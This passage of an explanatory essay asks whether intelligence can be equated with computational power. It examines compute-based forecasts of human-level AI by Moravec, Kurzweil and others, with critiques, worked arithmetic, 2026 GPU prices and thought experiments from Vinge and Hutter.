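# Is intelligence the same as computational power? What the assumption does to forecasts of machine capability

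## What would it mean to equate intelligence with computational power?

Computational power is the number of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a machine can carry out per second. Since the 1970s, many forecasters of human-level machine intelligence have used it as a stand-in for intelligence. They estimate how much computational power a mind needs, then use the rate at which computers are improving to predict the year they will reach that level. The roboticist Hans Moravec made some of the best-known early forecasts of this kind, and the approach is still used. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation built by a nonprofit research institute, treats computation, adjusted for better software, as the main input to AI capability.

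Equating intelligence with computational power is appealing because engineers can count operations and have decades of records of computer speed, while nobody has a comparable way to measure intelligence. It is harder to settle whether the substitution is legitimate, partly because its defenders and critics often argue about different claims.

### Identity, measure and pace

*Identity* is the claim that to be more intelligent is to compute more. Suppose two computers run the same chess program with a minute for each move, and one computer is ten times faster. The faster one looks further ahead and plays better. Someone who accepts identity would say that the extra computation is the extra intelligence. Now suppose the faster computer spends all night adding up random numbers, performing as many operations per second as before. That person has to call it just as intelligent as it was when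 playing chess, or else reply that only operations of the right kind count. That reply is sensible, but it abandons identity in its plain form, because it makes intelligence depend on how computation is organised and not only on how much there is.

Equating intelligence with computational power is also a much stronger claim than the view, common in cognitive science, that thinking is a kind of computation. Thinking could be a kind of computation even if systems with more computational power were not always more intelligent.

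*Measure* is the claim that computation tracks intelligence closely enough to stand in for it. In the same way, the height of the mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature closely enough for most purposes, even though it isn't heat. Epoch AI relies on a relationship like this when a developer doesn't disclose how much computation went into a model. In a survey of very large models, it compared each such model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose computation was known, and worked backwards to an estimate. When the researchers tried the method on models whose true figure they had, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is decent accuracy, but the method has a narrow range. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models of roughly similar efficiency, and declined to apply them to "reasoning" models, which do much of their computing while they answer.

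*Pace* is the claim that computation is the scarce input that sets the speed of progress. If a laboratory has ten promising ideas for training a better model but only enough chips to try two of them this month, more chips would help it find the good idea sooner. This is close to how people in the industry describe their work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that companies run so many experiments before a long and costly training run because they want to know that the method is right before they pay to scale it up.

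Someone can consistently believe that computational power limits the pace of AI progress without believing that it is the same as intelligence. A researcher with ten ideas to test may think that a finished model's intelligence comes entirely from its method, and still ask for more chips to run the tests.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less computation. Ranking the two models by the size of that run would put them in the wrong order, which counts against the measure claim, at least in its simplest version. The case fits the pace claim better. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had probably used more computation on GPT-5 overall once experiments were included, since the company's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion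 in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If so, OpenAI used that computation to find a better way to train the model. This is only one pair of models, and the figures are outside estimates, but the identity claim does little to explain why the model with the smaller final training run was more capable.

The assumption that computing power sets the pace of AI development can also fail. If good training data, electricity or skilled researchers ran short before chips did, more chips would not speed up development. *GATE* does not model the supply or quality of data, which Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations.

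### Operations, speed and total work

An operation is one elementary step of a computer's work. Forecasters writing before 2000 usually counted instructions, which are basic commands such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this number from memory", and measured a computer's speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The usual unit today is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training a language model consists of an enormous number of these operations. Bhatia (2026) explains in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* that the arithmetic is simple and is meant to make the model better at predicting the next word.

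FLOP (floating point operations) measures the amount of work a computer does, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. People often confuse the two, though they are as different as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Even *GATE*, a careful technical document, has a footnote that spells out FLOP as "floating point operations per second". The confusion matters in forecasting because a slow machine can do any amount of work given enough time. Predicting when computers will reach a certain speed is therefore different from predicting when somebody will have paid for a certain amount of work.

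Some current numbers give a sense of scale. *GATE* puts the Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP over a year of continuous running. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, according to Bhatia, and GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, took almost 10²⁷, more than fifty million times as much. One H100 at full speed would get through the 2018 total in five hours. The 2026 total would keep it busy for around 30,000 years, so a developer uses very many chips at once: a hundred thousand of them, at full speed, would need about four months. (Real chips run well below full speed.)

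The figure for GPT-6 Astra is an estimate, which Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026) traces to Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers calculate such totals from the size of a model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran, when they can find this information. An error of a factor of two would not be unusual. That hardly matters when measuring growth of fifty million times, but it can matter a lot when comparing two rival models from the same year.

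FLOP/s also does not capture everything that makes a computer useful. Chips have to move numbers in and out of memory and pass them to one another, and a chip cannot compute while it waits for numbers. A November 2026 item by Jason Li in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in operations per second grew only 2.6 times.

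### Training and inference

*Training compute* is the total number of operations used to make a model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its predictions improve. *Inference compute* is what the finished model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task. By convention, published figures for training compute cover only the final run and leave out experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) accordingly sorts the largest developers' chips by use into research, training and inference.

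*GATE* describes training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the parameters to any number of machines, but every answer costs money to produce. Training and inference can also substitute for each other. A chess engine with more time searches deeper, and a language model with more time can write out intermediate steps, or produce many candidate solutions and keep the best.

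*GATE* estimates that multiplying inference compute by 10 to 100 gives roughly the same benefit as multiplying training compute by 10. At the less favourable end of that range, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP and given a hundred times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained on 10³¹ FLOP. This substitution works only over a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Beyond that, running a small model longer stops helping, and further improvement requires a larger training run.

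One consequence is that a model has no single amount of computation. The same parameters can produce weak or strong performance, depending on how long the user lets the model run.

### Hardware and algorithms

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. A schoolchild who knows the trick multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, which takes three operations if we count the step from 100 to 101. The better algorithm makes most of the 99 additions unnecessary, instead of just getting through them sooner as a faster computer would.

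AI hardware and methods are both improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 1.7 years. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in method that gives the same performance with less computation, or better performance with the same amount. Studies collected in *GATE* found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test halves every 9 to 16 months, so on these figures methods have improved faster than chips. A better algorithm can also raise the output of every chip already installed, without anyone having to buy new ones.

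The child with the trick gets the same answer with about a thirtieth of the work, and most people would call that child brighter. This is awkward for anyone who equates intelligence with computational power. Forecasters who want to keep computation as their measure usually count better methods as extra computation and call the total *effective compute*.

### Why intelligence has no unit

The everyday notion of intelligence is barely a definition. Legg and Hutter (2006) observe in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that most people think they know intelligence when they see it. Most judge it by their experience of other people, which is good enough for deciding that one colleague is sharper than another. But this does not measure how much intelligence something has, and it is a poor guide to anything very unlike a person.

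Psychologists have had more success defining and measuring intelligence, within limits. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, described intelligence as a general ability "to act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Testers score a person by comparing their answers with those of other people of the same age, and set the average at 100. An IQ score therefore shows where a person ranks among their peers. The scale has no true zero, so a score of 140 does not indicate twice as much intelligence as a score of 70. Legg and Hutter, both computer scientists, grant that such tests are consistent and predict a good deal about people's later performance, but consider them plainly unsuitable for a monkey or a learning algorithm. Some of the tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that people once considered hallmarks of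 intelligence but that any cheap computer can do.

Legg and Hutter's working definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, including people, animals and machines. Turning this into a quantity requires choosing the environments and deciding how much each one counts. Two reasonable people could choose differently and rank the same two machines in opposite orders. Legg and Hutter went on to propose a formula that fixes the choice. The makers of modern AI tests face the same problem. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in November 2026 it changed the statistical method behind that score. Computational power, by contrast, is measured by counting operations such as multiplications, and nobody has had to revise the definition of a multiplication.

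Wechsler's definition of intelligence differs from Legg and Hutter's, but both are about what someone or something manages to do, and neither includes the number of steps it takes. A defender of computation can answer that doing well in many environments must take a great many steps. That may well be true, but it would show only that intelligence requires a lot of computation. This would support using computational power as a measure of intelligence, but not the claim that the two are the same thing.

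### The parts of a dated forecast

To predict the year in which machines will gain some capability, a forecaster needs a quantity that grows, its growth rate, and the level it must reach. When the quantity is computation, that level is usually called the *threshold*, and it is the amount the forecaster assumes is enough for the capability.

Take training compute as the quantity, starting from the 10²⁷ FLOP or so of GPT-6 Astra. For the rate, Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. For the threshold, take 10³⁰ FLOP, a number chosen here purely for the sake of the sum. The gap is a factor of 1,000, and the time needed to close it is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

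log 1,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 4.3 years

That gives a date around the end of 2030. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and it looks objective, but some of the inputs are much more reliable than others.

The starting quantity is the most certain of them, give or take a factor of two. The past growth rate is well documented, but most of the growth comes from companies spending more money. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year and chips have been improving by about 50% a year, which together account for the roughly fivefold annual growth in computation. If companies held their spending level and relied on better chips alone, the same 1,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

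The threshold, by contrast, can't be found in records of past computers. Moving it from 10³⁰ to 10³³ FLOP adds another 4.3 years to the forecast, and nothing in the history of chips or budgets favours one figure over the other. To defend a threshold, a forecaster has to say how much computation corresponds to a given level of capability, which requires identity or some version of measure. Pace is not enough, because someone can be confident that chips set the speed of progress without knowing how much more progress is needed. *GATE* makes this choice explicit by letting users set the requirement for full automation themselves.

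## Why does counting computation make forecasting easier?

Computing power has grown exponentially, so even a large error in the threshold changes a forecast relatively little. If a machine's speed doubles every year, a forecaster who sets the threshold a hundred times too low will be wrong by less than seven years. If the speed rose by the same fixed amount each year instead, that mistake would make the wait roughly a hundred times longer than expected.

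### The date formula

Call the present level of computation P, the threshold T and the yearly growth factor g. After t years the level is P × gᵗ. Setting this equal to T and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = log(T ÷ P) ÷ log g

A gap in computing power is often easier to work with as a number of doublings. A millionfold gap is about 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, so closing it takes about 20 times as long as one doubling. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100 adds about 6.6 doublings, whatever the size of the original gap.

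| Time per doubling | Wait for a millionfold gap | Extra wait if the threshold is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 30 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 40 years | 13 years |
| 2.5 years | 50 years | 17 years |

A large part of the method's appeal is that it works with rough estimates of the brain's computation. Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs to within a factor of 100, but a forecaster can still estimate the decade in which machines will match it. Mistakes about the growth rate matter more because they affect the entire wait. If a forecaster expects computation to double every year and it doubles every two years, a millionfold increase will take about 40 years instead of 20.

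The formula also works only if T exists. If machines lack something that extra computation can't supply, such as the right program, then no value of T is correct and the tolerance for error doesn't help. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued over this in May 1976 with John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the laboratory where Moravec worked.

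### Moravec's estimate of 1976

To compare a brain with a computer, Moravec needed a unit that applied to both. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, took one from information theory. A stationary rock does little computing, he reasoned, because anyone can predict what it will do next, whereas things that compute a lot change state in complicated and unexpected ways. He therefore defined "compute power" as the unpredictability of a system's next state divided by the time the system takes to get there. For a machine that can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, this comes to:

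compute power = log₂ N ÷ t bits per second

(When the states are not equally likely, each one contributes −p log₂ p ÷ t, where p is its probability and t the expected time of that change.)

He applied the definition to the PDP-10, a computer used for much of the AI research of the time. In a millionth of a second it could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities every millionth of a second, or 27 million bits per second. Because many sequences of instructions end in the same state, he cut the figure to 8.5 million. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. He put the gap at about a factor of a million.

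Under Moravec's definition, forty billion fair coins, each tossed a thousand times a second, would have exactly the compute power he attributed to the brain. His formula counts the states a system can reach, whether or not they are useful, so it can at best set an upper limit on intelligence.

Moravec's comparison of vision was better justified, because it compared a brain and a computer doing similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he assumed that the eye handles ten images a second. He judged the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges, so he estimated that it performs a thousand operations on every image. At a million points per image, that is 10 billion point-operations per second. A carefully hand-written program on the PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million-point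 image, or 6,250 point-operations per second, which is slower by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec then reduced the figure to about 100,000 PDP-10s, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

Moravec explained the importance of such gaps by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines struggled for years. He wrote that "with enough power (on good authority!) a shingle will fly". Engineers learned the finer points of aerodynamics later, from experience with bad aeroplanes. Moravec expected AI to develop the same way. Researchers with fast machines could try clumsy methods, see which worked and improve them, instead of hunting for efficient methods that might not exist.

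This is persuasive as an argument about pace, since it explains how computation helps people make discoveries. To get a date from it, Moravec also had to assume that a million PDP-10s would be enough. He reckoned that $1,000 bought a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so that much computing power would have cost about a billion dollars in 1976. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected the new microprocessors to cut prices a hundredfold in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that. Human equivalence would then cost a million dollars in about 1986. At the older rate, the same thousandfold fall would have taken until 1991.

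### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, doubted that any such number existed. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the available processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. On that view, computers might already be powerful enough, and the date of human-level intelligence would depend little on computation.

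Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed machines that could run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test using Moravec's own figures. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should be able to process one image as thoroughly as the human visual system does in under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. If speed was all that was missing, somebody should have been able to get a machine to fully understand a single picture by letting it run that long.

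This is a very good objection, because a shortage of speed alone can't explain why nobody could produce the result even once, however long the machine ran. Researchers lacked a program worth running for two days. Moravec could still have answered that people find such programs by trial and error, and that a researcher who waits two days for each trial won't get many. McCarthy left room for that answer by conceding that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase in power. He came close to accepting the claim about pace while rejecting the claim that computation measures intelligence.

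### The retina as a yardstick

The predicted date, 1986, passed without a human-level machine or the hardware for one. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the PDP-10's speed as just under 1 MIPS and the 1990 price of 1 MIPS as $1,000. A million dollars in 1990 therefore bought about a thousand PDP-10s' worth of computing, which is what Moravec had thought it would buy in 1976. Computers had become cheaper in those fourteen years, so his starting price must have been much too low.

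In 1998 Moravec began again, with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

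Moravec estimated that the whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all brain tissue computes as densely as the retina does, matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. His 1976 estimate was a million PDP-10s, or roughly a million MIPS, so it had risen by a factor of 100 in twenty-two years.

Moravec did not expect anyone to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000. Personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed to become about a million times faster, which would take 20 doublings. Computer performance was by then doubling every 12 months, which would put the date at about 2017. At the 1980s rate of one doubling every 18 months, it would be about 2027. Moravec predicted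 that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would be powerful enough before 2030.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions on each, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and took the match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Moravec's calculation from the retina had given a billion MIPS for the brain, an efficiency of 1 in 300 would have sounded just as plausible.

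In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which the journal published with Moravec's replies, Anders Sandberg questioned both yardsticks. He noted that MIPS figures depend on the test program and the chip's design, so they suit comparisons between similar machines running similar programs and may mean little when comparing a computer with a brain. Moravec replied that he drew his figures from several sets of test programs, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. His reply addresses the concern about comparing computers, but not the one about comparing a computer with a brain.

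Sandberg also thought the retina might be untypical, because it is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He compared the two by number of neurons instead of volume, which made the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. On Moravec's method, that implies between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but this correction lowers it. He then made a separate estimate from the wiring of the cortex. At one instruction per signal, 10¹⁴ links carrying about 100 signals a second come to 10 billion MIPS. His lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000. At one doubling a year, that shifts the forecast date by 13 years, which is a long time, but leaves the forecast otherwise much the same. A 2020 report on "biological anchors" by the researcher Ajeya Cotra later made a similar spread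 of thresholds part of the method.

Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. He admitted that the retina might be more or less computationally dense than the rest of the brain, so his estimate could be off in either direction. He dismissed counting signals because the same amount of switching can produce very different results in differently organised systems, and only the results matter. That is a fair point, but it also rules out his own 1976 method, which multiplied the number of neurons by how often they could switch.

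### Processors or knowledge

Moravec based his claim about pace on the period from 1960 to 1990, when AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed this to shrinking budgets, which took researchers from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s and cancelled out the fall in the price of computing. After 1990, the computing power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, and machines began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

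Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, suspected a selection effect in Moravec's examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected slow processors to hold them back. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster chips would do little for the fields they chose, and Moravec had drawn his trend from the fields most likely to fit it.

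Moravec answered that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human cleverness is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether machines would also acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got an enormous computer, but held that at the time computer power determined how fast the field progressed. He never quite answered the question about knowledge. Language models have since made the distinction between knowledge and computation less clear, because they acquire knowledge through training, which takes computation. But they train on text, so they still depend on people having written it.

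Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher in Poland, cited Japan's fifth-generation project, a government programme of the 1980s. It rated its computers by logical inferences per second, a unit much closer to thinking than raw computation. Duch thought little came of the project. In his view, machines needed the right structure as well as speed, and nobody yet knew how to represent common sense, time or space in a program. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed, since a human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's. The Japanese case still counts against him, because a machine can perform a great many inferences even if nobody has worked out which ones are useful.

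Moravec gave another example that counts against his own argument. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of the machine, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

### Fewer researchers, faster computers

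Hanson had also asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with a workstation each succeed in year 20.

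If the funders dismiss half of the researchers and double the computing power of the others, the date for human-level AI moves to year 19. With 125 researchers and eight times the power each, it is year 17. If they dismiss 99% of the field, leaving ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each, it is year 14, six years earlier than if they dismiss no one.

Moravec did not believe this last result. Each date was conditional on the remaining researchers making all the necessary discoveries in time, and he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error. He wrote that many discoveries depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Yet his arithmetic does not include the number of researchers. The dates are calculated from hardware alone, on the assumption that the research will be finished by then.

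Hanson pointed out that an equation was missing for how quickly a given number of people with a given amount of computing make successful discoveries. Without such an equation, if large groups of researchers worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The date formula has the same gap. It predicts when a certain amount of computation will be affordable, but it doesn't show that the discoveries will arrive on the same schedule.

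### Kurzweil's route to 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the method furthest in *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that matching one human brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. He predicted the "Singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, for 2045.

Kurzweil also changed the growth rate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book, he argued that better knowledge of how to build computers produces faster computers, which in turn produce knowledge more quickly. This loop gives ordinary exponential growth. If the money that people spend on computing grows exponentially as well, the growth rate itself keeps rising. His records suggested that computer power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century,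 every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005. The curve he fitted to those records puts the calculations per second that $1,000 buys at 10 to the power E, where:

E = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00

For 1900 this gives E = −5, or about one calculation a day. E passes 16, the value for one human brain, in 2023, three years later than the date Kurzweil gave elsewhere.

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how Kurzweil gets from 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain to a Singularity in 2045. Ten billion brains would together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will match all living human brains. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶,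 which would give each year's new machines a billion times the capacity of humanity.

AI Impacts could find no reason for Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the multiple. It is unclear why that multiple should transform the world if matching the whole human race in the early 2030s does not. The arithmetic isn't quite consistent either, since the curve in Kurzweil's appendix does not reach 10²⁶ for $1,000 until 2049. More important, Kurzweil described the machines of 2045 as a billion times more powerful than "all human intelligence today", and he had measured that intelligence by adding up calculations per second. This comes very close to claiming that intelligence is the same as computational power. By this measure, two people of average ability have twice the intelligence of one, even if neither can solve a problem that the other can't.

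Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone was not sufficient. He expected scientists to learn the brain's methods by scanning it, and to have effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts notes that he showed that this research was growing fast but did not work out how many years it would need, so he had no separate formula for dating the software.

### What $1,000 buys in 2026

We can now use prices to check both men's hardware dates. A graphics card is the cheapest way for a private buyer to get a lot of arithmetic. CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils GeForce RTX 5090, 5080, 5070 Ti and 5070 GPUs* lists the speed of Nvidia's current cards on 32-bit numbers. For prices, *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (Kampman, 2026) reports a November sale, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) gives the October price beside the original one, and TechSpot's *The Best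 GPUs of 2026* (2026) gives the price of the largest card.

| Card and price | Speed, FLOP/s | FLOP/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti at $1,199 (sale, November 2026) | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 3.7 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 5080 at $999 (original list price) | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 5080 at $2,000 (October 2026) | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 5090 at $6,500 (November 2026) | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

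Moravec's threshold was 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, and a graphics card, like the Connection Machine, reaches its rated speed only on work that suits it. But the sale-priced card comes within a factor of three of the threshold, with three years of the decade left. That is impressive for a 1990s forecast about the price of computing. The forecast came out well partly because Moravec allowed some margin. Computing power per $1,000 rose from 1 MIPS in 1990 to the equivalent of 37 million in 2026. That is 25 doublings, or about one every 18 months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he saw at the time.

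Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is still about 270 times what $1,000 spent on that card buys. The chips in AI data centres are better value because they can do faster arithmetic on shorter numbers. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on them at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² "bit-operations" per second, a unit that counts each operation once for every bit in the numbers involved. For $1,000, that is about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is above Moravec's threshold but 57 times below Kurzweil's. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, $1,000 would buy only about a seventh of Kurzweil's figure. If the amount a dollar buys keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the current rate according to Epoch AI, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second in about 2035, at least twelve years later than he predicted.

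The growth rate accounts for much of the error. In an earlier study of graphics cards, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the cards used in machine learning. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time was one year in 2005 and would be shorter by now.

In 2026 the price of computing rose for private buyers. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found an increase of 35% in three months. The RTX 5080 has doubled in price since its launch, which cancels one doubling of computing power per dollar for its buyers. One cause is the AI industry's own demand for chips and memory, so the success of AI has delayed the date when Moravec's home machine becomes affordable.

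Programs need computation for training as well as for running. Moravec expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training and then copy the results into every robot. He was right about the copying but underestimated the training. A model like GPT-6 Astra takes about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and to finish in four months, a developer needs roughly two million times the speed of an RTX 5070 Ti.

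## Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

If intelligence and computational power are the same thing, running a mind faster must make it more intelligent. Thought experiments are a good way to test this, because they let us change a mind's speed and nothing else.

### A dog mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would "add up to any human insight". At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours. The natural guess is that the dog would have a huge number of thoughts in that time, but only dog thoughts.

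Suppose, for illustration, that a human brain performs a hundred times as many operations per second as a dog's. A dog's mind run a hundred times faster would match the human rate, and anyone who equates intelligence with computational power would have to call the dog as intelligent as the person. Vinge added in passing that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. Rewiring would change how the operations fit together, but not necessarily how many there are.

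The dog example appeals to intuition, because nobody knows what a dog would learn in a thousand years. But the same point holds for a pocket calculator, which could still only calculate if it ran a million times faster.

Vinge thought speed mattered. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that each minute of their time gives the prisoner almost two years to plan an escape. Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than a sped-up human-equivalent one.

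The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares this with baking, where one baker can beat another by making cakes faster, making more of them or making them better. Somebody who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but it is much less clear what ten times the quality of thought would be. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom never properly defines intelligence and uses three different conceptions of it.

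### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the definition of intelligence given earlier, worked out how extra speed affects a mind's decisions. He considered an agent that receives information from its environment and acts on it. He imagined speeding up the agent and the environment together, then each separately.

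To compare the cases, suppose the agent performs 1,000 operations and receives one observation each second, as measured by an outside clock.

| What runs ten times faster | Operations per second | Operations per observation | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Agent and world | 10,000 | 1,000 | None |
| World only | 1,000 | 100 | Better informed, less thought through |
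| Agent only | 10,000 | 10,000 | More thought through, on the same information |

An agent that speeds up together with its world does exactly what it would have done anyway. If someone moves a simulated town and its residents to a computer ten times as fast, the residents have the same conversations and make the same mistakes. They could detect the change only by looking out at the real world, where people would now seem slower but, as Hutter remarks, no dumber. The town now gets through ten years of history in one year of outside time, which may be very useful to people waiting for its inventions, but its residents make no better decisions than before.

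Speeding up only the world has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter gives the example of working with colleagues who are slow to respond. If they answered faster, you would know more each time you made a decision, so your decisions could improve even though your brain performed no more operations per second. The gain stops when information arrives faster than you can absorb it.

The agent benefits more directly when it alone speeds up. It can think longer about each observation, which Hutter regards as a key aspect of intelligence, so it should make better decisions. But from the agent's point of view, new information arrives very slowly. A doctor who thinks ten times as fast while waiting for a blood test can consider many more rare diseases but still has to wait for the result. Hutter suspects that thinking can extract only so much from limited information, though he finds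 this limit much less clear than the one on absorbing information.

The agent performs 10,000 operations a second both when everything speeds up and when only the agent does, yet its decisions change only in the second case. Operations per second therefore can't explain the better decisions. The amount of thought the agent can give to each observation is a more likely explanation, though more thought helps only if it is useful.

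Hutter also considered spending the extra computation on more agents instead of faster ones. No individual then becomes more intelligent, although a larger society may produce more inventions each year. Although ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, Hutter saw no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part, which is a problem for Kurzweil's practice of adding up brains.

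### The Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter then raised a harder case. Two programs always give the same answers, and one of them is faster. Is the faster one more intelligent? According to the formula that he and Shane Legg had already published, it isn't. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a sum:

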